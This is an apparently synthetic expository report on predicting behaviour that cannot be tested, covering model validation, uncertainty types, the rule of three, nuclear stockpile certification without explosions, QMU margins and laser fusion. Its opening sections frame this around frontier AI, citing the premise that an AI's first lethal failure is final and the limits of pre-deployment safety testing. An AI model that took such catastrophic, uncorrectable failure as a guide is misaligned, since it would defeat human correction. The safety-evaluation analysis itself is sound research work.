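# Sciences that must predict behaviour in regimes they cannot test

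## Why some behaviour must be predicted without a test

Engineers and doctors mostly learn whether something works by trying it. A carmaker crashes a few cars before it sells the model, and a drug company gives a new medicine to volunteers before doctors may prescribe it. People must make some decisions without such a test because nobody can produce the conditions that matter most beforehand. Governments, for example, have to judge whether an ageing nuclear warhead would still explode as designed, how high a sea wall should stand, and where to bury waste that will stay dangerous for longer than any state has lasted. A regime is a range of conditions within which a system behaves in broadly the same way, as water does between its freezing and boiling points. A regime is untestable if its conditions matter for a decision but nobody can try them out before deciding.

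A regime may be impossible to test for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same case. Law or policy may forbid the test. A state that has renounced explosive nuclear testing, for example, cannot set off a warhead to see whether it works. The test may cause the harm that people want to avoid, as releasing a new virus in a city would. The event may be too rare, like a flood that comes once in ten thousand years on average, or the process too slow, like the corrosion of a waste canister over a hundred thousand years. There may be only one system, as with the Earth's climate, where no second Earth can serve as a control. Or the system may not exist yet, as when a regulator must judge a new reactor from its drawings.

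The reason a test is impossible determines what other evidence is available. When tests are banned, researchers can use the records of old tests and experiments on components. When the events are rare, they can use measurements of smaller ones. When the process is too slow to test, they can study natural analogues, which are natural or historical systems that have already passed through similar conditions, such as an ore body that has lain underground for millions of years. When only one system exists, they can study its past.

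This report compares these fields because of artificial intelligence. The critical regime for AI is the range of conditions in which a system is capable enough that people could not correct its failure afterwards. A trial inside that regime would carry the same danger as real use, so developers would have to predict the system's behaviour from weaker systems or safer settings. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) summarise the premise as "the first lethal failure is final". They take the premise from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

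### Checking a model against the world

Where nobody can run the trial, people run a model, usually a set of equations that a computer solves approximately. Verification checks how well the program solves the equations. Validation checks how well the equations describe the world, by comparing the model's predictions with observations to see whether the model represents the real system well enough for a stated use. These are essentially the definitions in the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012). Validation is the harder of the two. Babuška and Oden argued in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (2006) that programmers can verify a code with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck.

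Most models also contain numbers that theory does not supply. Modellers adjust these until the output fits known data, a step called calibration or tuning. Agreement with the same data afterwards is weak evidence, since the modellers arranged it. An out-of-sample test is stronger because it uses observations that were not used to build or calibrate the model. Weather forecasters get one every day, which gives them enough comparisons to rank forecasting methods easily. In a set of next-day forecasts for Norman, Oklahoma, that the National Research Council committee reproduced, 90% of the actual maximum temperatures fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast. Under the crude rule that tomorrow will be like today, the same share fell within 14°F.

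The committee illustrates the harder case with falling balls. Experimenters time the falls of a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball from heights of up to 60 metres, to predict how long a softball would take to fall 100 metres. Their model has two uncertain numbers, the acceleration of gravity *g* and a coefficient of air friction. Physicists know *g* very well, but the committee treats it as uncertain to show how calibration works. The initial range for *g* is 8 to 12 metres per second squared. Even without air friction, when the fall time from a height *h* is √(2*h*/*g*), that range gives predictions from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. The measured drops narrow the ranges of both numbers, so the calibrated model predicts a much narrower range of times for the softball.

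That prediction is an extrapolation because it lies outside the range of conditions that the data cover. In the tests, no ball fell further than 60 metres, and none of the balls was a softball. A softball's size and density lie between those of the three tested balls, but its surface is different. Air friction depends on a ball's smoothness and speed, while the model uses a single coefficient throughout. The calculated error band accounts for uncertainty about the coefficient's value, but not for the possibility that using a single coefficient is wrong. The committee wrote that how to widen the band to include this possibility is an open research question.

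Real problems have many more dimensions than the falling-ball problem, and the distinction between predicting inside the data and predicting beyond them begins to blur. The committee noted that, with enough parameters, virtually any new problem lies outside the region enclosed by a finite set of observations. It concluded that simply calling a model "validated" is unjustified. A claim of validation has to specify the quantity, the accuracy and the conditions for which it holds.

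### Why a match is not a proof

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (*Science*, 1994) that no one can verify or validate a model of a natural system. At the time, US agencies were using such models to argue for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

They used "verification" to mean showing that a model is true, which is more than checking its code. This is possible only in a closed system, where the premises include everything that affects the result. A groundwater model is open because its inputs, such as how easily water passes through the rock, come from samples far smaller than the blocks of rock in the model, and each measurement relies on further assumptions. When prediction and observation disagree, modellers know that something is wrong but often cannot tell whether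 the fault lies in the main theory or in a supporting assumption. They learn even less when the two agree, because several different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel unnoticed. Concluding from a match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, as in "If it rains, I stay at home; I am at home; so it must be raining."

A match between a model's predictions and observations confirms the model to some degree. More observations, and more varied ones, make it more probable that the model is sound. Oreskes and colleagues therefore defended tests under conditions quite unlike those at the intended site, a practice some repository modellers had dismissed as a waste of resources.

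The paper's criticism of calibration was harsher. Some hydrologists split their data in two, tuned the model on one part and "verified" it on the other. The model typically fit the second part badly, so the modellers tuned it again, using the reserved data for calibration as well. The paper calls the result "forced empirical adequacy". A good fit to the past also does not guarantee accurate predictions, because an input error too small to show over twenty years may grow large over ten thousand, and the system itself may change. The paper cites a review of five audits that compared old predictions with what had since happened and found that none of the models had predicted accurately. In several cases the modellers had calibrated on a record too short to show the system's natural range.

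The logical part of this argument applies to every empirical claim, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, so it cannot separate a shaky groundwater model from the mechanics used to send spacecraft to Mars. The audits are stronger evidence, though there are only five. Other fields had the same disagreement. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) reports that some ecologists thought validation essential, some thought it impossible, and some held that a model can only be invalidated. Part of the disagreement is about what "validation" means. Someone who asks only whether a model is adequate for a stated use does not claim that the model is true, so the logical argument does not apply. Oreskes and colleagues had already responded that if "adequate" means adequate to show compliance with a regulation, somebody still has to ask whether the regulation is adequate.

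### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty is real variation from one device, event or year to the next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and affects every case in the same way. For example, a wrong assumption in a model is wrong every time anyone uses the model.

*Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, uses a contrived example to distinguish manufacturing variation from incomplete knowledge. The report reviewed how US weapons laboratories compare a warhead's margin, its distance from the point of failure, with the uncertainty about that margin. In Scenario A, the designers know the physics well but the factory works to loose tolerances, so 90% of the devices work and 10% do not. In Scenario B, the devices are practically identical but the designers are unsure about the properties of a material, so there is a 90% chance that all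 the devices work and a 10% chance that none does.

Someone who relies on a single device has a 90% chance of success in both scenarios, but adding a second device helps only in Scenario A. There, both devices fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so at least one works with probability 99%. In Scenario B the spare fails whenever the original does, so the chance of success stays at 90% however many devices there are. The committee proposed to report such cases as a "probability of frequency". The frequency of success is almost certainly 0.9 in Scenario A, whereas in Scenario B it is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1.

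One successful test in Scenario B would settle the question for the whole stockpile, but in Scenario A it would reveal very little about the next device. A ban on testing therefore matters most when the uncertainty is epistemic, because spare devices can't substitute for a test in that case. Real stockpiles involve both kinds of uncertainty, and the National Academies committee conceded that analysts often have trouble separating them. It also found no clear way to judge how close a new problem is to past experiments without relying heavily on expert judgement.

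### What a clean record is worth

When testers run many trials and none fails, they can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, then *n* trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same derivation for small clinical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, hence the name "rule of three".

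By the rule of three, a thousand trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would turn up less than one time in twenty. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that such side effects may still be possible. The number of trials needed grows quickly as the bound tightens. Testers need 29 clean trials to get below 10%, and 2,995 to get below 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* quotes a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Demonstrating that by the rule of three would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous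 flight for a single aircraft.

Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes independent trials drawn from the same distribution as later use. Trials can be dependent without anyone noticing, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

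A change of conditions weakens the bound even more. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers tested it with little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. If, hypothetically, ten of a thousand clean test drives took place in snow, the bound for driving in snow is the one for ten trials, about 26%. The 0.3% bound still holds for the mix of weather in the tests, but this owner never drives in that mix.

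In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) show how to correct for a mismatch between tests and use by giving extra weight to tasks that will be more common in use than in the tests. The correction works only if testers know how the two distributions differ and the tests include every task that matters. Li, Hays and colleagues also point out that if the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials provide no information about future ones.

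The clean record therefore addresses only one of the two kinds of uncertainty. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make this explicit in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for writing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In their method, the amount of testing supports confidence about aleatory uncertainty. The claim that the statistical model fits the situation at all is separate and needs its own support.

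### Four levels of access to evidence

The amount of support available for that claim depends on whether the system exists, whether people can observe it and whether they can test it. Barrett and colleagues sort decisions into four levels on this basis.

1. The system exists and engineers can test it directly. They know how far their simplifications depart from the truth, and they can check the answer against the system itself.
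2. The system exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively, because its environment is unbounded, its behaviour adapts or the important events are rare. Direct evidence covers part of the range, and theory and similar systems have to carry the rest.
3. The system does not exist yet but is of a known kind. Assessors cannot check the answer, so they check the argument against predecessors, tests of components and mature theory.
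4. The system is unprecedented in kind. What remains is analogy, the historical record of comparable transitions and theoretical argument, and experience can check neither the answer nor the argument.

Epistemic uncertainty comes to dominate further down the list, but decisions are still possible there. Barrett and colleagues place most novel safety-critical engineering at level 3, where licensing authorities routinely approve designs. They also think developers can move a system from levels 3 and 4 up to level 2 by adding controls, developing it step by step or deploying it gradually. A gradual approach helps only as long as the early steps resemble the later ones and a failure along the way leaves time to correct it.

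They put the superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument at level 4 and give a "next-generation system" as an example of level 3. An AI system on the edge of the critical regime could fit both descriptions. Which one is right depends on whether its predecessors' behaviour is still a guide to its own, and more clean tests on the predecessors would not settle that.

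## Certifying nuclear weapons without exploding them

The United States set off its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992, after 1,054 tests by its own count. Engineers can still take a warhead apart, inspect it and fly it on a missile with the nuclear material removed, but they are not allowed to explode it. Each year the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories must still assess whether the weapons are safe and would work, and their assessments go to the president and Congress.

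The halt began as a temporary measure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), a 1992 law limited testing and banned it after September 1996 unless another state tested, which several have since done. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. The United States therefore refrains from testing mostly because successive presidents have chosen to continue that policy.

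Ending nuclear tests removed little statistical evidence of reliability, because the tests had never provided much. Miller, Brown and Alonso's *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (1987) put the usual number at fewer than ten per weapon type, including tests during both development and service. Even ten successes in ten identical trials would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 26%, and these trials were not identical. The National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations* (2002) concluded that testing had never provided a statistical basis for confidence and was never intended to. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories exploded about one stockpile weapon a year, nearly always a newly built one. These tests showed whether the factory had reproduced the design, but gave little evidence of how a warhead would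 perform after thirty years in storage.

### What replaced the tests

A modern US warhead has about 6,000 parts, and engineers can test all but a few of them as often as they like. A ban on nuclear explosions restricts tests only of those few, which make up the nuclear subsystem. This consists of a primary, the fission stage that goes off first, and a secondary, which the primary's energy sets off.

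Inspection is the first substitute for explosive tests. At the time of the 2002 review, technicians took apart 21 or 22 randomly chosen warheads of each type every two years. They ran functional tests on the non-nuclear parts of about 70% of them, and rebuilt the rest without their nuclear material for test flights. The sample size is based on the chance of missing a flaw. If 10% of a type's warheads had a flaw, the chance that a random sample of 22 would include none of them is 0.9^22, or just under 10%, so a single round of inspection would find the flaw about nine times in ten. It would miss a flaw that affected 2% of the warheads about 64% of the time.

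Inspectors can find a crack or a patch of corrosion, but they cannot see how it would affect the explosion. To study that, the laboratories use experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a study by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three kinds. In hydrodynamic experiments, scientists put a stand-in for plutonium under so much pressure that it begins to flow like a liquid. In subcritical experiments, they compress real plutonium with high explosives, as a weapon does, but in a way that cannot start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States carried out 34 subcritical experiments between 1992 and May 2024. The third kind uses machines that briefly create the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion in a laboratory. One of these machines is the National Ignition Facility, a giant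 laser whose designers' early predictions of fusion failed.

None of these experiments reproduces the whole sequence of a nuclear explosion, so the laboratories connect the pieces with computer simulations. The codes contain four adjustable numbers, which weapons scientists call knobs, for processes that nobody understands in detail. Modellers set the knobs so that the output matches data from old nuclear tests and experiments on similar devices. The 2009 National Academies committee said these four knobs represent the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion.

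This is calibration, which always risks correcting the wrong thing. A simulation may disagree with a test because its physics is wrong or because it solves the equations on too coarse a grid, and adjusting a parameter can make the two agree in either case. The committee found that the laboratories did not separately estimate the errors from coarse grids. The laboratories did examine how the output changed when they varied the inputs, but they often assumed, without saying so, that a code with imperfect physics can still calculate well how sensitive the result is to its inputs.

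### Did the old defects need explosive tests?

Long before the tests ended, people debated whether such a programme could suffice. In an unclassified 1983 study, *Some Little-Publicized Difficulties with a Nuclear Freeze*, Jack Rosengren argued from past defects that a test ban would severely weaken the country's ability to keep its weapons reliable. Opponents of a ban often cited the study.

Ray Kidder, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore, reviewed Rosengren's examples in *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report*. Livermore is one of the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts. When Rosengren defended the study, Kidder replied in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*. He argued that nobody had needed a nuclear test to find or correct the defects in three of the warheads, the W56, W58 and W68, and that three others, the W45, W47 and W52, had entered the stockpile without adequate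 testing. In his view, none of the six showed that a thoroughly tested stockpile would need more tests.

Members of Congress then asked Livermore to let Kidder study the matter further. The laboratory agreed, and also had three of its managers and designers write a separate report, the one by Miller and colleagues. They reported that a third of all designs deployed since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that nuclear tests had revealed the problem in three-quarters of these cases. Kidder finished *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* the same month, and concluded in it that the much-cited record of 14 troubled designs had little if any relevance to the 1987 stockpile.

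Both accounts include the W68, a warhead for submarine missiles. Routine inspection showed that its chemical explosive was decomposing. Livermore rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive that had already been used in a nuclear test during development, and then exploded one to check. The yield was lower than the designers had predicted, and in 1987 they still could not explain why. But it was high enough for the Navy, provided that crews followed certain maintenance procedures.

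Kidder was right that the test neither found the original defect nor fixed it. But it also showed that experienced designers did not know which production details mattered, which is what worried Miller and colleagues. Without knowing what caused a small shortfall, nobody can promise that the next one will also be small.

The earlier US moratorium on nuclear testing, from 1958 to 1961, provides better evidence. Seven new designs entered the stockpile during it. When testing resumed, four of the 24 designs then in the stockpile turned out to have problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve. Miller and colleagues also recalled that the laboratories had begun to lose skilled people after only three years.

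The history of the W52, an Army missile warhead, is the closest thing to a controlled trial of certification without testing. In 1959 two accidents with its chemical explosive killed six people at Los Alamos, the other design laboratory. The designers switched to a safer explosive and, because of the testing moratorium, checked the new version only with non-nuclear experiments and calculations. They were so confident that they did not test it at once when the moratorium ended, and it went into service in April 1962. When they exploded one, it gave only a fraction of the expected yield, too little to be of military use. Within three months they had redesigned the warhead and successfully tested the redesign.

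A second discovery affected more weapons. Designers had known how fast certain radioactive material in their warheads decayed, but had misjudged how the decay would affect the explosion. Tests of aged W45 and B43 weapons produced half the expected yield, and seven designs from both laboratories had the same sensitivity to ageing. This was epistemic uncertainty. Having several kinds of warhead gave less protection than it seemed to, because their designers shared the mistaken belief.

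These cases date from the early 1960s, when computers were primitive, but a later weapon, the W80 cruise-missile warhead, also failed unexpectedly. It had passed non-nuclear experiments at the lowest temperature it was supposed to withstand. In a nuclear test at that temperature, just as the weapon was ready for deployment, the primary gave a small fraction of its expected yield, not enough to set off the secondary. The designers modified it and a second cold test succeeded, but in 1987 they still could not reproduce the first failure in calculations from basic physics.

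Kidder answered that the weapons in cases like these had not been thoroughly tested. Miller and colleagues replied that no weapon ever is, because nobody can afford to test every combination of temperature, age and handling. They had a point, because if every failure counts as proof that the earlier testing was inadequate, no failure can count against relying on a "thoroughly tested" stockpile. The 2002 National Academies committee nevertheless sided largely with Kidder, judging that almost all the problems either had not required nuclear tests to correct or had come from inadequate testing during development. It also noted that all the failures had appeared within three years of a weapon's entry into the stockpile, an age that today's warheads passed long ago.

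That last observation offers limited reassurance because, as the same committee wrote, the military usually replaced weapons before ageing became a pressing issue, so there were few old warheads in which an old-age failure could have appeared. The record does give a reason to leave proven designs alone, since the worst surprises came after designers had changed something or when they tested a condition for the first time. But some changes are unavoidable, because suppliers close, regulators ban materials, and ingredients deteriorate, as those of one compound in the W68 did within two years even under refrigeration. The committee's remedy was to keep every change within the range that past tests had explored.

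### Margins, cliffs and the ratio M/U

In the early 2000s the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU, to decide whether a given change stays within that range. They list the events that must happen in turn for the weapon to work. Each event is a gate, which the weapon passes if some measurable quantity is high enough. For each gate they compare the margin with the uncertainty.

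Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) use a petrol engine to explain the idea in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a review by the JASON group of scientists who advise the US government. Let *x* be the energy of the spark and *R* the energy that the burning fuel releases. The ordinary way to estimate the error in *R* is to multiply the error in *x* by the slope of the curve relating *R* to *x*, δ*R* = (∂*R*/∂*x*) δ*x*. With several independent inputs, one squares the error in *R* due to each input, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. The method works if the curve is close to a straight line over the whole range of the input error.

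In an engine, a spark above a certain strength ignites the fuel, which then releases almost the same energy however strong the spark is. A weaker spark does not ignite it. The curve of energy released against spark strength drops steeply at this threshold, and the drop is called a cliff. A little above the cliff the curve is nearly flat, so the standard formula, which multiplies the error in the spark by the slope of the curve, gives almost no error in the output. The engine looks extremely dependable, though a slightly weaker spark would stop it. A warhead has the same kind of cliff, because a primary that releases too little energy fails to drive the secondary properly.

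In QMU, analysts estimate how far a quantity's operating value is from the threshold for failure. The 2009 National Academies committee defined the margin *M* as the best estimate of the quantity minus the best estimate of the threshold. The uncertainty *U* is how far the quantity might fall below its estimate plus how far the threshold might lie above its own. Eardley and colleagues subtract *U* from this difference and call the result the margin, so their ratio *M*/*U* is exactly 1 lower for the same gate and the same *U*. Ratios from the two reviews therefore can't be compared without adjusting for this.

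Suppose a gate has an expected value of 8 ± 1 and a threshold of 5 ± 0.5, in arbitrary units. In the 2009 convention, *M* = 8 − 5 = 3, *U* = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and *M*/*U* = 2. In the JASON convention, the margin would be 1.5 and the ratio 1. How likely the weapon is to fail at this gate depends on what the two uncertainties mean.

If they are hard limits, failure is impossible. The quantity cannot fall below 7, and the threshold cannot rise above 5.5.

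If the uncertainties are standard deviations of independent normal distributions, the gap between quantity and threshold has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The margin of 3 is 2.68 times that, so the chance of failure is about 0.4%.

They could also be the scales of independent Cauchy distributions, which look like bell curves but have much heavier tails, so extreme values are more common. The scales of independent Cauchy errors add up, here to 1.5, and the chance of failure is ½ − arctan(3/1.5)/π, or about 15%.

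Raising the expected value to 9.5 brings the ratio to 3, which helps a great deal if the distribution is normal but very little if it is Cauchy.

| Meaning of the uncertainties | Chance of failure at *M*/*U* = 2 | Chance of failure at *M*/*U* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | 0 | 0 |
| Normal standard deviations | 0.4% | 0.003% |
| Cauchy scales | 15% | 10% |

If the errors followed a Cauchy distribution, the ratio would have to be about 32 for the chance of failure to fall to 1%. Eardley and colleagues say people usually describe such long tails as the chance that something is "broken". They add that there are too few data on the nuclear parts to determine the shape of the distribution, so the laboratories estimate it from simulations and expert judgement.

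The 2009 committee found that the laboratories had no agreed rule on whether *U* meant one standard deviation or two. In the example above, if the uncertainties of 1 and 0.5 were each two standard deviations, the chance of failure, assuming a normal distribution, would fall from 0.4% to about 4 in 100 million, while the ratio would still be 2. The laboratories tried to estimate hard limits but did not fully trust the results, so they wanted a ratio well above 1.

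The committee still called QMU "a sound and valuable framework". QMU made the laboratories quantify uncertainties as well as margins and showed them where more research would help most. A change in the ratio over time can show when an ageing part needs replacing, even if the ratio itself is hard to interpret. But the committee found that the list of gates was incomplete, and the ratios cannot reveal a failure at an unlisted gate. It concluded that QMU could not be reduced to a set of formulas and would depend on the judgement of experienced designers for the foreseeable future.

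Eardley and colleagues proposed measuring how good that judgement is by dividing the number of nuclear tests that had confounded the experts by the total number of tests, which they put at nearly 1,200. From informal conversations at the laboratories, they guessed that about 24 tests had done so, a rate of 2%. (The best-known surprise, the Castle Bravo test of 1954, was far more powerful than its designers had predicted.) For comparison, they recalled that NASA had once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in a hundred thousand, while the actual rate was between one and two in a hundred.

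The 2% figure is only a guess, since nobody had gone through the records to calculate it. It is also hard to apply to warheads in service. Eardley and colleagues thought it was probably too high for them, because some tests had deliberately explored areas of uncertainty and the modern weapons had been analysed more than their predecessors. Miller and colleagues had given a reason to suspect it is too low. They wrote that designers predicted first tests well because they built generous margins into new devices, and that predictions began to fail later, when designers trimmed those margins to turn a device into a weapon or tested it at extreme temperatures. A success rate drawn mostly from the easier tests is therefore weak evidence of how well designers can predict results under harder conditions.

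### How close is close enough

The 2009 committee had found that only expert judgement could determine how close a new problem was to past experiments. This mattered because the government was considering a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and hoped to certify it without a nuclear test. *QMU and the RRW Program*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, said that this could be possible in principle. It cited the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, which nobody had tested before its use. In 1945 designers had predicted yield to within a factor of two without any test data.

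That precedent has limited relevance. The Hiroshima bomb was a gun-type weapon, a simple design. The 2002 committee doubted that anyone could certify new designs untested without a substantial loss of confidence, but it made an exception for simple designs of this kind. An error of a factor of two would also be far too large for a modern warhead. In the worked example, it could reduce the expected value of 8 to 4, which is below the threshold.

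The committee's argument about margins was more persuasive. Designers of existing missile warheads had squeezed as much yield as possible out of little weight, which left these weapons with lower ratios than a heavy bomb such as the B83. The committee thought that the laboratories could certify a copy of the B83 with only insignificant changes. The replacement warhead could be heavier for its yield, so its designers had moved away from the cliffs. They could not move away from all of them at once, because a change that makes the primary stronger can also make a nuclear explosion in an accident more likely.

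A certifiable design would thus have to be "close enough" to tested ones, with ratios above 3 or so, and preferably lie between two successful designs rather than beyond them. The committee admitted that the laboratories had no accepted measure of closeness and that it could not supply one. It mentioned some statistical candidates, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new case lies from a group of old ones relative to the spread within the group. To use such a formula, one must first list the properties to compare. For the W68, every known difference had seemed harmless, so a distance calculated from those differences would have been small.

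The committee suggested two methods that avoid part of this difficulty. The laboratories could check whether any proposed definition of "close enough" would have flagged the weapons in the archive that went wrong and cleared those that did not. They could also design a non-nuclear experiment in which their theory predicts abnormal behaviour, and see whether it occurs. Correctly predicting a failure is better evidence for a model than reproducing another success, because a model that can only reproduce successes would miss the failure.

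### The 2025 order to resume testing

The laboratories completed their most recent certification on 22 September 2025, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). A few weeks later, President Donald Trump announced he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions, and others thought it meant missiles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would involve the other parts of a weapon and no nuclear explosion.

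Officials have since repeated that there is no technical need for an explosive test. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, endorsed the latest certification before a Senate committee, Navy Times reported. The same week Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told another Senate panel that the administration was still working out how to implement the order, and did not rule out full-scale underground explosions. Wright said in May that the country need not resume explosive testing but acknowledged that the president could still choose to, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026).

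Much of the case for a test has little to do with whether the warheads work. The US administration alleges that Russia and China have secretly conducted small nuclear tests, which both deny, and some advocates of testing see it as a bargaining tool. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that resuming tests would mainly help America's rivals by giving them a chance to catch up, since the United States has far more test data and better computers. More recent US steps have concerned other countries' activities. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reported that the United States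 was seeking mutual visits to nuclear sites with China.

Some experts also hold that only explosions can verify ageing warheads. A successful explosion would largely rule out a mistake common to every warhead of a type, but only for that type, at one age and one temperature. The W80 passed nuclear tests before it failed in the cold. Eardley and colleagues doubted that renewed testing could ever make the archive broad or deep enough for confident statistical analysis. The government's target for preparing a test is two to three years, so an answer would not come quickly.

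### Ageing plutonium and retiring designers

The pit, the plutonium core of the primary, would be the hardest part of a warhead to replace in quantity. Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium from within. In 2002 the National Academies committee reported estimates that pits would last more than 50 years, and expected accelerated-ageing tests to narrow those estimates. Fifty years was a lower limit on their life, but a pit made in 1980 will reach it in 2030. Accelerated tests also require extrapolating from metal that has aged quickly to metal that has aged slowly. Eardley and colleagues wanted the laboratories to build a database of measured ageing effects and use QMU to decide what needed attention first in each weapon.

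The designers have aged too. One who was 30 at the last test turned 64 in 2026. Miller and colleagues warned in 1987 that without tests the laboratories' judgement could decay in as little as three to five years. The 2002 committee expected a gradual handover to people who had never taken part in a nuclear test, and thought it manageable because these successors would have the archive, better instruments and much better codes. That forecast is hard to check, because a decline in judgement would show up in wrong predictions about nuclear explosions, and there are no explosions to compare the predictions with.

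The laboratories again have to judge many changes at once, because the NNSA is running five programmes to modernise warheads while rebuilding the factories that make their parts. Its internal plan of July 2024 listed 46 investments in scientific facilities over twenty years, 35 of them new buildings. GAO found that the agency had not planned for staff in the same way. The contractors who run the sites had estimated that the extra scientific workforce would cost $1.2 billion a year, more than the agency had expected to spend under the plan on staff, equipment and facilities combined. Officials considered the estimates unreliable, left them out of the plan and did not intend to analyse them further. GAO recommended further analysis, and the agency outlined steps it plans to take.

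## Laser fusion as a test of simulation codes

People who certify warheads with simulations seldom find out whether an untested prediction was right. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser that began operating in 2009, allowed such a check. Physicists at Livermore used their codes to predict that it would ignite a capsule of fusion fuel, which no laboratory had done, then fired the laser and measured the result.

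NIF's 192 beams enter a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser, called a hohlraum, and heat it until it gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a tiny capsule in the middle, and the recoil drives the rest of its shell inwards. This squeezes the fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, nuclei fuse and release neutrons and alpha particles (helium nuclei). The alpha particles heat the surrounding fuel, which causes more fusion. Ignition is the point at which this self-heating adds energy to the fuel faster than the fuel loses it. The usual practical criterion, from the National Academy of Sciences, is that the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered to the target.

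### Why the designers expected it to work

Much of the evidence came from Nova, Livermore's previous laser. In 1990 the fusion programme set twelve goals for Nova in preparation for a larger machine. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) examined how far the results would have to be extrapolated. On NIF the fuel's radius would have to shrink by a factor of 25 to 35. In the Nova arrangement most like NIF's, experimenters had aimed for a factor of 20 and achieved 10.

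The modellers' explanation was that their projections came from two-dimensional calculations, which could not represent the unevenness of Nova's few beams. New three-dimensional calculations gave 10 for Nova, as observed, and 35 for NIF. The explanation was reasonable, and Nova capsules had reached 24 in a hohlraum of another shape. But the modellers found it after seeing the result, and no experiment on Nova could check the figure of 35.

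Nova produced other surprises. When the designers switched to gas-filled hohlraums, temperatures fell and more laser light scattered back, so several results no longer met the goals. The committee was reassured that the programme had dealt with its difficulties without much change to the planned laser, though those difficulties could equally have suggested that more would follow. It also pointed to an apparent reserve of energy, since simulated targets ignited with about 1 megajoule (MJ) and NIF would supply 1.8 MJ, but the size of that reserve depended on the accuracy of the codes. The committee concluded that ignition was likely but not guaranteed.

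Some outsiders were more doubtful. Stephen Bodner, a former director of laser fusion research at the US Naval Research Laboratory, predicted in 1995 that instabilities and magnetic fields would spoil the symmetry of the implosions, according to AIP's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016). The JASON advisers studied the plans ten years later, and in their report, *NIF Ignition*, Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues (2005) wrote that at 1 MJ, the most the plan allowed at first, small unfavourable changes in a few calculated parameters would prevent ignition. They thought success in the first attempts in 2010 was possible but unlikely, and expected "unknown-unknowns" that only experiments could reveal. They also urged the programme to adopt QMU, the method of margins and uncertainties that the laboratories were developing for warheads, which a Department of Energy review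 was still suggesting in 2010.

### The failure of 2012

The National Ignition Campaign, a two-year series of experiments with complete targets, ended on 30 September 2012 without achieving ignition or an intermediate goal, significant heating by alpha particles. The laser had exceeded its design energy and power, and the targets were better than expected, but the results were about a factor of ten short. Christopher Deeney, an NNSA official, said in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012) that if the codes had been accurate, he would have been announcing ignition.

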